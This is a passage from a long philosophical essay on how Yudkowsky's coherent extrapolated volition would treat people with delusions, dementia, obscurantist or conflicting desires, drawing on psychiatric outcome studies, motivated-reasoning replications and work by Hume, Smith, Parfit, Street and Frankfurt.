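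Direct insertion removes the stubborn Fred's desire for box A but leaves his desire for the diamond and his dislike of being contradicted. Gradual development may not change his mind for a while, since he refuses to discuss the subject, but experience could gradually make him more willing to. Yudkowsky says a helper might, among other things, let the original Fred make his own mistakes so that he takes more care with future boxes.

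Such people don't fit Yudkowsky's measure of distance very well. The stubborn Fred understands what it would mean for the diamond to be in box B but won't accept that it is. Yudkowsky's advice to respect a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees doesn't settle the matter either, because this Fred has refused to hear it.

Yudkowsky's rule was that an AI should not guess when there was too much muddle and spread. It should leave the question open and ask a programmer, or shut down safely. In discussing humanity's volition as a whole, he also suggested that an instruction to do something should weaken much faster with muddle and distance than a warning against it. If we applied this to the man with the delusion, his extrapolated horror at the attack could count against it even though his wishes were too confused for us to know what to do for him instead.

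*Extrapolating an Obscurantist's Volition*, an online forum post, considers an obscurantist, someone who is proudly ignorant and opposes the spread of certain knowledge, even to themselves. The post argues that little of this person's identity would remain after extrapolation. One commenter disagrees, arguing that a mercenary who loses his money is unhappy but still a mercenary.

A lot depends on what the obscurantist wants. If someone doesn't want to know whether she carries the gene for an incurable disease, we can respect that wish completely by giving the information to the model and keeping it from her, as the post's author points out in a reply. It is harder to respect the wish of someone who wants to act as if she did not know.

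A commenter gives the example of a woman with cancer, for whom conventional treatment has a 10% chance of success and homeopathy 0.1%. She believes that nobody can know whether homeopathy works, and that she must therefore put its chances at 50%. If she values survival at 100, homeopathy is worth 50 to her and conventional treatment 10. With accurate beliefs, homeopathy is worth only 0.1, so her volition seems to be conventional treatment. But she may also value always deciding as if the chance were 50%, for its own sake. If she values this at more than 9.9, she will choose homeopathy even with accurate beliefs.

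The commenter finds this plausible because people have often died for their beliefs. But most of them thought their beliefs were true. The extrapolated woman would have to die for a belief she no longer held, only out of loyalty to the rule. Some people might do this, as some keep a vow to a god they have stopped believing in, but I expect most would drop the rule along with the belief that justified it.

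Another commenter replies that the problem can't arise for CEV, because Yudkowsky's formula also says "were more the people we wished we were" and "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". If the obscurantist doesn't want her desires to change, there is no personal CEV of her. This protects her, but it would protect delusions too. The man who fears his neighbour would certainly object to a procedure that began by assuming the neighbour was innocent. If we let him decide how to extrapolate him, we can't correct him. If we ask what he would decide after the correction, we have already overruled him. (Who may set the standard of improvement is a question for a later section.)

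### Infants, brain damage and dementia

Some people's present minds may contain too little to extrapolate from. Yudkowsky raises this concern about infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. He writes that if we extrapolated only their individual volitions, we might find that they lacked the moral and social complexity to want what the rest of us would call rescue. The idea that a six-month-old should grow into an adult comes from its genes and parents, not from its own mind. If we gave the infant only more knowledge and intelligence, we might get what he calls a super-infant, which would never become human in the ordinary sense.

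He thought this was a real moral question with no obvious answer. A future civilisation might let such minds go their own way. Or it might decide which states of mind are a good enough starting point and require everyone else to grow into one first, as a six-year-old has to grow up before making certain choices. He thought that diverting the infant from growing into an adult would be "following philosophy off a cliff". This was one reason he started from humanity's combined volition instead of granting each individual's separately. Other people's wishes for the infant could then count.

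An adult with a delusion, unlike the infant, has developed most of the desires and abilities that extrapolation needs. Dementia differs from both. In *Decision-making capacity for treatment in psychiatric and medical in-patients*, Owen, Szmukler and colleagues (2013) suggest that conditions such as dementia should mostly affect a person's understanding, through attention and memory. The man who fears his neighbour can follow an explanation of the water test and reject it, whereas a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease may not be able to keep it in mind.

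Suppose she keeps asking to go home to her mother, who died decades ago. If we correct only her belief that her mother is alive, her extrapolated self will grieve, and may then want only comfort and familiar company. If we also restore her memory, she may want to see her grandchildren and finish putting her affairs in order. These are recognisably her wishes, but they come from the woman she was at sixty, and extrapolation is supposed to start from the mind she has now. Someone whose brain was damaged at birth has no earlier self to restore, so whoever does the extrapolating would have to invent one.

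### Do people endorse the correction afterwards?

Hospitals often treat people with delusions against their will, and researchers have asked patients later whether this was right. *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, by Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, covers 2,326 involuntary patients recruited in eleven European countries between 2003 and 2005. About 62% had a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Patients rated their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and the researchers counted any score above 5 as approval. After one month, 55% approved, and after three months, 63% did. At three months, 24% gave a 10 and 13% gave a 0.

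The researchers interviewed only about half of the eligible patients at first, and 1,613 of the 2,326 they interviewed were still taking part at three months. Approval in the original group would be about 44% if everyone who dropped out disapproved, and about 74% if they all approved. Priebe's group also followed 778 patients from 22 English hospitals and interviewed 396 of them again after a year. Only 40% of those thought their admission had been justified.

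Some of the patients who approved had probably never objected. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a 2022 Norwegian study, found that when researchers asked involuntary patients after admission, nearly a third already said they wanted to be in hospital.

Approval also varied widely between countries, from 46% to 86% at three months, and differences in diagnosis, initial symptoms and social circumstances did not explain this. Such variation would be odd if approval mainly showed that a patient had recovered from a delusion. Priebe and colleagues think national laws and clinical practice may be partly responsible. Patients with schizophrenia were less likely to approve than others. The researchers suggest this may be because these patients more often lack insight into their illness.

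A smaller study in London supports the corrective reading more directly, because it separated patients by how far they had recovered. Psychiatric News' *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication* reports that 83% of those who had regained full capacity to make treatment decisions thought others had made the right decisions for them, compared with 41% of the 59 patients who had not fully regained it. We would expect this difference if people tend to endorse a correction once they can think clearly. But recognising that one is ill can count as a sign of regained capacity, so some of the difference may come from how assessors judge capacity.

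Patients' answers also depend on what they are asked. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a South African study, two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only slightly more than a third were pleased to have been there. Patients with mixed feelings told Katsakou, who also worked on the European study, that they had needed treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but that a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have been enough. These patients were objecting to coercion, so we can infer little from their answers about whether they were glad to lose a belief.

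Psychiatric treatment is only a partial analogue of extrapolation. Researchers asked patients whether they approved of their admission, but a patient could be delighted to be free of a delusion and still resent how it happened. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, reports that 57.7% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. Treatment also often leaves the delusion in place, and it changes much besides beliefs, including sleep, mood and energy, whereas extrapolation could in principle change one thing at a time.

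Another difference is that the patient who approves afterwards has lived through the treatment. When we act on an extrapolated volition, the actual man still believes that his neighbour is poisoning him, and the version of him who would thank us may never exist. Later approval also can't rule out the replacement reading, because a treatment that turned the patient into somebody else could make that new person grateful for it.

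### Binding a future self

It would be better evidence if the person had asked for the correction beforehand. Some people do this with a psychiatric advance directive, a document setting out how they want to be treated in a future crisis. *Whose voice is heard?*, a 2026 paper on the ethics of these documents, traces them to the "psychiatric will" proposed by psychiatrist Thomas Szasz and notes that their legal force varies between countries. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* (2025) describes self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, in which people request involuntary treatment while recognising that they will probably refuse it at the time.

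Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey sent to a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 people who said they had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, 565 explained their views in their own words. According to *Survey Study Examines Reasons For Endorsing Self-Binding Directives*, a summary of the results, 82% of these endorsed self-binding directives, mostly because illness impaired their decisions. These respondents may not be typical of people with bipolar disorder, let alone of people with lasting delusions, and they were judging the idea of a directive, which is easier to like than having one enforced.

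Still, these people expect their judgement to change and say in advance which judgement they want others to follow. This partly answers the replacement reading, because the standard comes from the actual person and not from a corrected model of them. It also resembles Yudkowsky's requirement that we extrapolate people as they would wish. But only someone who has periods of clear thinking and knows what happens in between can do this. A man who has believed for thirty years that he is the Messiah has had no recent period of clear thinking in which to write the document.

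A person could also write a directive while deluded. Mark, certain that he was an undercover agent, could write that if he ever came to doubt his mission, nobody should listen to him. Most of us would ignore this, even though he wrote it first and meant it sincerely. We follow a directive because we think its author was reasoning better at the time, not just because it is the earlier wish. Somebody has to judge whether the author was reasoning better. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* reports that researchers want an assessment of the person's capacity and an independent review among the safeguards.

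*Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) describes Swiss rules, in force since 2013, that require doctors to follow an advance directive unless it breaks the law or they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. But in a self-binding directive, the patient asks doctors to overrule those current wishes.

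The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further, according to Healio's *Most patients with bipolar disorder support self-binding involuntary treatment directives* (2021). It rejects the notion of impaired decision-making capacity and has called for an end to involuntary treatment. On that view, a directive Mark wrote while he believed in his mission would have the same standing as one he wrote while he did not, and neither could justify forcing treatment on him.

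## More thinking and greater intelligence: can reasoning change what a person wants for its own sake?

In Yudkowsky's banana example, a person who "thought faster" would have a better plan but would still want a banana. If reasoning can never do more than this, a cruel person who thought faster would just be better at cruelty.

### Hume's argument

The philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that we can learn by reasoning what is true and what causes what, but that this knowledge doesn't move us unless we already care about something. A man who learns that a mushroom is deadly drops it because he wants to live. If he wanted to kill somebody, the same fact would give him a motive to keep it. Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions", and that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

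In a later book, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy. Asked why, he says sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Each answer explains one desire by another, so the answers have to end with something the man simply wants, and no reasoning produced that last desire.

Hume allowed that we can call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, or when we choose means that won't achieve it. Later Humeans usually add that reasoning can expose inconsistency, as with Francene, whose preferences among three cities ran in a circle. In all these cases, reasoning starts from desires the person already has.

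Even a Humean can accept that thinking does more than find means. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1981), mentions someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to work out what would make for one. Suppose she decides on a concert. She may come to want the concert for its own sake, because it would be her entertaining evening and not just a means to it, like the bus ride there. Her new desire still grew out of an older, vaguer one. A vengeful man can reason the same way. He starts out wanting to get even, thinks hard about what that would consist of, and ends up with a detailed plan that he finds satisfying in itself.

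### Smith on systematic justification

The philosopher Michael Smith agrees with Hume that nobody acts without a desire, but thinks reasoning can give us new intrinsic desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly. For Smith, correct deliberation includes systematic justification, which means asking whether our desires would make more sense together if we added some and dropped others.

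Suppose a man wants his daughter to get over her fever, his neighbour's back to stop hurting, and the stranger crying on the train to be all right, but has no general desire that people not suffer. That desire would explain and justify the other three, as a general law explains separate observations, so he has some reason to acquire it. It would not be a means to his daughter's recovery, and it would commit him to caring about people he has never met. If acquiring the desire in this way counts as reasoning, then reasoning can give him a new end.

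Smith also claims that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in any situation. He thinks this is part of what we mean when we talk about reasons, since we argue about them as if there were an answer for everybody to find. As evidence for convergence, he points to old and bitter disagreements that moral argument helped to resolve, such as those over slavery and women's rights. But he accepts that convergence is not guaranteed, and his theory implies that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no moral reasons.

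But systematic justification can organise cruel desires as well as kind ones. A man might enjoy seeing his servant flogged, his rival humiliated and a stranger's dog beaten. A general desire that others suffer would explain and justify all three. If unity among desires gives a kind man a reason to extend his kindness to strangers, it seems to give this man a reason to extend his cruelty to them too.

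Smith could answer that the cruel man should also take account of what other people conclude. In reply to the example of a successful criminal who sees no reason to spare his victims, Smith says the criminal is intellectually arrogant, because he sticks to his own opinion and gives no weight to the arguments of everyone who disagrees. This is fair if the criminal is claiming something about what everybody has reason to do. But if he says only that he likes money and doesn't care about his victims, he isn't claiming to know better than anyone else, so it is harder to call him arrogant.

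### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

In a 1999 essay, Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula has a single aim, to make other people suffer as much as possible, and he makes no mistakes of fact or logic in pursuing it. Extrapolating his volition would reveal no conflict to resolve. Gibbard can still condemn him, because on Gibbard's theory calling somebody irrational expresses our own standards, but those standards would not appear anywhere in a model of Caligula's mind.

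Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that some desires are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with a person's other desires. His best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares a great deal about how he will feel on any future day except a Tuesday. When a Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain as anyone would. But if he needs an operation, he will choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the agony will be just as bad on Tuesday and that he will hate it.

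Parfit asks us to agree that this is irrational. If it is, Hume was wrong, because the man's mistake is in what he wants. Caligula might then be making a similar mistake, although it is easier to agree that indifference to one's own agony is irrational than that indifference to other people's is.

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She calls characters like Parfit's man and Gibbard's Caligula "ideally coherent eccentrics". On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on their own values and what follows from them, so such an eccentric would have no reason to change. She thinks this sounds absurd mostly because we picture an ordinary person with one odd habit, when we should work out in detail what such a creature would have to be like.

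*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, describes Street's two versions of the Tuesday example. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, so he spends Monday arranging for agony on Tuesday, and Tuesday trying to escape it. This is almost like a different person taking over his body once a week, and we might object to Monday's man because he is harming somebody else.

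In the second, the man (whom Street calls Indy) stays indifferent on Tuesdays too. He regards the pain calmly, as a Buddhist monk might when walking on hot coals. This makes him seem much less irrational, since he may not be suffering in the ordinary sense.

Chappell objects that Indy no longer has a preference about Tuesdays. Indy sensibly wants to have his pain when it won't make him suffer, and because of his odd constitution, that happens to be on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice one morning that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday.

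To test whether Indy is really indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will cause the suffering, and if he picks Tuesday, it will first convince him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If he is really indifferent, he will choose Tuesday, but then he no longer looks reasonable. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays.

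I think Chappell is right that the calm Indy is not the man in Parfit's example. But Street can accept that Indy chooses the intense suffering, and say that he is very strange but has made no mistake by his own standards. Chappell objects that the choice seems irrational. Most of us share that intuition, but the man does not, and extrapolation has to work with what is in his mind.

### Would a cleverer man give up his indifference?

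We can agree with Parfit that the indifference is irrational and still doubt that any amount of thinking would remove it. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay, argues that enough thinking would. The orthogonality thesis, which its defenders apply mainly to AI, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The essay replies that a fully rational hedonist would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start to care about pain on Tuesdays. It argues that a being vastly cleverer than any human would likewise realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

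The essay's author compares this to evolution. We can imagine someone brilliant at everything else who thinks evolution is false, but we wouldn't expect a very good general reasoner to stay wrong about it. Clever people who don't care about others seem to be a counterexample, but the author replies that clever people also disagree about unsettled questions in the philosophy of mind, and this doesn't show that perfect reasoning would leave those questions open. The argument does require that there be moral truths for the reasoner to discover. The author is about 85% confident that there are, and puts the overall probability that the orthogonality thesis is true near 50%.

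One commenter on the essay replies that Parfit's man doesn't lack intelligence and already knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary label. In the commenter's view, the man is acting in accordance with his coherent extrapolated volition, and the problem is just that "it's a ridiculous thing to want". Another commenter distinguishes procedural rationality from substantive rationality. Procedural rationality means following processes that we can describe neutrally, such as weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, and roughly corresponds to intelligence. Substantive rationality means responding correctly to the reasons there are, and roughly corresponds to wisdom. A person could have the first without the second.

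This commenter compares sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a coherent and defensible view. On this picture, reasoning moves a person along a strand towards a centre that depends on where they started, and nothing marks one centre as the true one. The essay's author replies that reasoning also lets us grasp new truths. For example, someone might realise on reflection that being indifferent to what happens on Tuesdays makes no sense.

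"Thought faster" describes procedural improvements. If the essay is right, such improvements would be enough to correct the man. Otherwise, whoever carries out the extrapolation would have to add their own rule against ignoring Tuesdays.

Gradual development might end the modelled man's indifference to future Tuesdays. If he lived for a year, he would go through about fifty Tuesdays, and on each he would regret what he had arranged for himself. Most people would learn from this. But Parfit stipulates that the indifference is a "bare fact" about the man, so we can't assume that regret would end it. If it did, we could describe the change as learning or as conditioning, like training a dog to avoid an electric fence.

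*On the limits of idealized values* admits that anyone who bases value on idealised attitudes has to accept the values of some coherent eccentrics, such as people who maximise suffering or eat bricks. Few real people resemble them. Carlsmith describes human values as disordered, which gives reasoning room to change them, because a person with conflicting desires will often have to change some of them to become consistent.

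### When two desires clash

Suppose Nora is both kind and vengeful. Years ago, a business partner cheated her out of her savings. He is now poor and has children to support, and he has applied for a job with a friend of hers, who asks what she thinks of him. She can recommend him, say nothing, or tell a lie that will ruin his chances.

When Nora compares recommending him with saying nothing, she thinks of his children and prefers to recommend him. When she compares saying nothing with lying, she prefers to say nothing, because she hates hurting people. But when she compares lying with recommending him, she remembers what he did to her and prefers to lie, because she would rather ruin him than reward him. Her preferences are circular, so whatever she does, there is something else she would rather have done.

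Reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the circle.

| Preference that Nora reverses | Her new order, best first | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Lying over recommending | Recommend, say nothing, lie | Helps him |
| Saying nothing over lying | Lie, recommend, say nothing | Ruins him |
| Recommending over saying nothing | Say nothing, lie, recommend | Leaves him alone |

All three orders are consistent, and each changes only one of her original preferences. So even if we change as few preferences as possible to make her consistent, we could extrapolate her into either a kind woman or a vengeful one.

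Asking which of Nora's desires is stronger doesn't by itself resolve her circular preferences, because the strength of each desire depends on which comparison she is making. We would have to choose the comparison at which to measure them. If her kindness were always worth 60 to her and her revenge 50, she should help him, but then her preferences wouldn't be circular. She would be torn but already consistent.

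Smith's systematic justification does better, because it takes the rest of her desires into account. If Nora is kind to strangers, to animals and even to people who are rude to her, her wish to ruin her old partner is an isolated exception, and her desires would be more unified without it. But she might instead care a great deal about people getting what they deserve, tipping good waiters generously, delighting when bullies lose their jobs, and refusing to speak to a cousin who evaded his taxes. Her softness towards her partner would then be the exception. In both cases the procedure favours one of her conflicting desires over the other, but it does so because that desire fits better with most of what she already wanted.

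She could also keep both desires by limiting them. "Be kind to everyone except people who have cheated me" is a consistent policy. It may look less elegant than kindness to everyone, but that gives her a reason to change it only if she also wants elegance or fairness. If we say she should drop her vengefulness because she wishes she were not vengeful, we are relying on that wish and not on consistency alone.

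The same thing happens with moral opinions. Carlsmith's Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two. He can't consistently hold all three opinions. Giovanni would give up the third and decide that distance or something else matters. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who made this kind of example famous, gives up the second and concludes that people should donate much more. They give up different opinions because they start out more confident of different things.

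In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, which they define as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate, so people may not always need to resolve such conflicts. If Nora both wishes her partner well and wishes him harm, her mixed feelings may be a fair response to a man who has done something terrible and is now suffering. Yudkowsky would call this muddle, and would want an AI to be cautious about acting on it. But if extrapolation removed the muddle first, the AI would see a clear preference that the actual Nora doesn't have.

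### Does skill at reasoning make people more partisan?

Hume's argument leaves open what happens when actual people think harder. One well-known experiment seemed to show that people who are good at reasoning use it to defend what they already think. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested 1,111 American adults on how well they could interpret the results of an invented study. They first measured each person's numeracy, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Some people then saw results for a skin cream, and others saw results for a ban on carrying concealed handguns. One version of the gun problem used these figures for the number of cities:

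| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75 ÷ 298 = 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 21 ÷ 128 = 16% |

People had to calculate the last column for themselves. Crime fell in a larger share of the cities that had a ban, though the ban looks harmful at first glance because 223 is the biggest number in the table. Another version swapped the headings, so the correct answer was that crime was more likely to rise with a ban. Overall, 59% of people got their problem wrong.

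Numeracy helped people with the skin cream question whichever answer was correct, but it helped with the gun question mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Among people who got seven of the nine numeracy questions right, those whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to answer the gun question correctly than those whose side it didn't. Among people who got three right, the gap was 25 points. These gaps are estimates from a statistical model, and the 20-point difference between them has a margin of error of 16 points.

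Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that a voter who is wrong about gun control has almost no effect on policy, but one who disagrees with all their friends about it may lose those friends. So numerate people do the arithmetic only when they dislike the answer that seems right at first glance. If this is right, people were using their intelligence to serve a desire to belong, as Hume would lead us to expect, and it made their beliefs about guns less reliable.

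The result has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test on 2,355 Americans chosen to represent the population, using questions about gun control and four other divisive topics. One of the original researchers had confirmed in advance that the sample was representative enough. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, politics made a difference of 19 points among less numerate people and only 2 points among more numerate ones, the opposite of the original pattern, although the contrast between the groups was not statistically significant.

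Other attempts to reproduce the original finding have given mixed results. An Australian team reproduced it. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect among 746 Western Europeans who answered questions about immigration, but the more numerate people were not more polarised. Persson and colleagues found no general effect in a replication with 3,000 participants.

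*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) describes that replication and reports a new study of 1,000 adults, which also found no effect of political identity. But when Yu and Opfer looked at people's prior beliefs instead, the more numerate did use their skill selectively, even with the skin cream, which has nothing to do with politics. This analysis was unplanned, and Stagnaro's team had looked for a similar effect of prior beliefs and found none. Yu and Opfer also showed the same figures as coloured lines instead of a table, and 56% of people answered correctly with the lines, compared with 43% with the table. The lines helped just as much with guns as with skin cream.

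So we have little reason to think that a cleverer person would generally be more partisan. But Stagnaro's results don't suggest that cleverness removes partisanship either, since the 9-point advantage for welcome answers appeared at every level of numeracy. These experiments compare people who already differ in numeracy, so they can't show how one person would change if they became more numerate. They also test how people read data, not what people want. Voters on both sides of the gun debate generally want less crime, even when they misread the table.

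### Does an ethics class change what students do?

A better way to test whether reasoning can change what people want is to give them a moral argument and observe what they do afterwards. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, reviewed the few earlier studies of ethics teaching, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations to student charities. They suggested that the teaching had no overall effect, but he thought there were too few to support a conclusion.

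He then ran a controlled trial with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer at the University of California, Riverside (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer 2020). They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article defending vegetarianism, could watch a video about it, and spent 50 minutes discussing it with a teaching assistant. The other did the same for charitable giving. According to Scientific American, the researchers chose meat partly because students' attitudes to it are unstable and their behaviour is easy to measure. The researchers then checked anonymised records of the students' campus meal card purchases without the students' knowledge.

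Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports that meat fell from 52% to 45% of the first group's meal-card spending, and that the researchers saw no sign of a return to old habits over two months. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) presented these early results at a conference, with data on 1,143 students, and described them as tentative. In a later paper, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, they note that a separate study by Jalil and colleagues also found that students bought less meat after learning about the ethics of eating it.

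A fall of seven points is large for one class, but about seven-eighths of the original share remained. The average also doesn't show whether a few students gave up meat altogether or many cut back a little. The cards don't record what students ate elsewhere, and two months is short compared with the fifty years over which Yudkowsky imagined a person growing up.

It is also unclear whether the argument was responsible. The students may have reacted to the video, or to classmates who disapproved of eating meat. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel thought the argument was the least likely cause, while his co-authors thought reasoning played a bigger part. If the video influenced the students by making animals' lives more vivid, they were more like Denny, who would give up his piano if he pictured the lives he could save, than like Smith's fully rational person.

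Even if the argument was the cause, Hume could explain the result. In the article, the philosopher James Rachels argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, and that the taste of meat doesn't justify what happens on factory farms. A student who already hated cruelty would learn that her lunch involved cruelty and would order something else, without changing anything she wanted for its own sake. Smith could reply that another student might have cared only about her own dog, then come to care about pigs because she could find no relevant difference between them and the dog.

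We could tell the two students apart by asking what they would do if a company started selling pork grown without any pigs. Both might go back to bacon, since neither has stopped liking it. But if the second student kept worrying about the pigs still on farms, even though she no longer had any part in their treatment, the class would have given her a new desire.

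## Becoming the person one wishes to be

Nora is torn between helping the partner who cheated her and ruining him. She could ask herself which of these desires she wants to have. If she dislikes her vengefulness and wishes she could get rid of it, that seems to settle what she should tell her friend. Yudkowsky's clause "were more the people we wished we were" makes such wishes part of the extrapolation.

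The clause is the best support for the corrective reading. More knowledge mostly removes desires that depend on mistakes, and more thinking can organise cruel desires as well as kind ones. But someone who wants revenge and has all her facts right may still wish she didn't want it. We can then use her own standard, rather than ours, to change what she wants for its own sake. Yudkowsky calls what we are "human" and what we wish we were "humane", and he wanted extrapolation to take account of both.

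### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky's main example is a Fred who has decided to murder a man called Steve. He works out Fred's volition as follows:

1. Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped.
2. We look inside Fred's mind, which humans can't do but a powerful AI perhaps could. Fred believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill. He also hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone.
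3. We model how this hope would develop. It gets stronger over the years, even after Fred learns that celestial beings are a myth.
4. We trace the history of his decision. He wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and the talk of protecting people is a rationalisation.
5. We reduce the hatred in the model. The modelled Fred rejects his desire to kill Steve and is horrified at his earlier self.

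Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation, but suspects we would call it short if people routinely modified their own minds. We would then see Fred's regret about Steve much as we see his regret about an empty box.

The conclusion depends on Yudkowsky's stipulations. Fred would still wish to be free of hatred after he stopped believing the myth that the wish came with, whereas some people would lose their ideals along with their religion. Hatred is also Fred's only motive for wanting to kill Steve. If Steve really did hurt people and Fred cared about them, Fred might still want to kill Steve after he stopped hating him.

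The case is also easier because Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, so we might change his mind just by showing him his real motive, as the printout did for the green-shoes campaigner. To see what the wish adds, we can imagine a Fred who knows that he hates Steve and sees nothing wrong with killing out of hatred, but wishes he were a calmer man. Only that wish could save Steve, because more self-knowledge would not change this Fred's mind.

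The modelled Fred's horror is weaker evidence than it seems, because weakening a motive tends to make people disown what it led them to do. Suppose Fred's hatred pushes him towards murdering Steve with a strength of 80, and his revulsion at violence holds him back with a strength of 50. If we reduce the hatred to 20, he spares Steve and is horrified that he ever planned to kill him. If we instead reduce the revulsion to 10, he kills Steve and may be ashamed that he hesitated. So we can't use his later regret to decide which motive to weaken, and have to rely on his wish to be free of hatred.

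This clause, then, also amplifies something Fred already has. It weakens his hatred by strengthening one of his ideals. If he had wished to be less squeamish, the same procedure would have made him a more determined murderer.

People may also have no settled ideal. Yudkowsky accepts that extrapolating someone's wish to be better can increase spread, because a person who hasn't decided who to be could make hundreds of other decisions differently. Extrapolating that wish can also reduce spread. For example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

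### Why should the higher desire win?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of second-order desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Sider summarises his terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will is whichever desire produces their action. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

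Frankfurt uses the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts to show that someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. The doctor would like to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but he doesn't want to take it, so he doesn't want the craving to be his will.

Frankfurt also compares three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. The wanton addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is happy to have his craving and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to regain it if he lost it. A Pomona College page on the paper explains that, for Frankfurt, having a free will means being free to will what one wants to will. The unwilling addict is therefore not free, because he acts on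 a desire he doesn't want to act on.

Yudkowsky's clause would remove the unwilling addict's craving, as it removed Fred's hatred. It would keep the willing addict's craving and the violence of an offender who endorses being violent. The wanton addict has no wishes about his own will, so the clause may not change him.

Gary Watson, another American philosopher, objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are only more desires. An addict who craves a drug and wants the craving not to move him to act has two conflicting desires. The fact that one is about the other doesn't explain why it should count as what he really wants. If it needs support from a third-order desire, that desire will need support too.

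Carlsmith raises the same problem in *On the limits of idealized values*. His example is Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't. People who idealise desires usually imagine an ideal Harriet who has lost the sadism and kept the wish. Carlsmith asks why the wish should take priority when both are just desires.

Watson suggested looking at what people value, meaning what they judge worth doing or having. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good about doing this, however much he wants to. If Harriet similarly judges that her co-worker's suffering would be bad, we have a reason to side with her wish to lose her sadism, and that reason doesn't depend on the wish being second-order. If she wants to lose her sadism only because it keeps her awake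 at night, her wish has no more authority than a wish to lose a headache.

Frankfurt later answered the objection by appealing to wholeheartedness. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compares a person with conflicting desires to someone adding up a column of figures. She checks her total and stops when she is confident that further checking would give the same result. She could go on checking for ever, but stopping there isn't arbitrary. Harriet can similarly stop asking whether she really wants to lose her sadism once she has no reservations about losing it. In a later essay, Frankfurt described wholeheartedness as being satisfied with one's desires, which means having no restless wish to change them. This satisfaction isn't a further desire, so it doesn't need a higher one to support it.

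This suggests that, when extrapolating, we should follow a second-order desire only if the person holds it wholeheartedly. If Harriet is sure that she wants her sadism gone, we should remove it from the model of her. If she secretly relishes it and would miss it, she is conflicted about what kind of person to be, and we would have to treat her volition as muddled.

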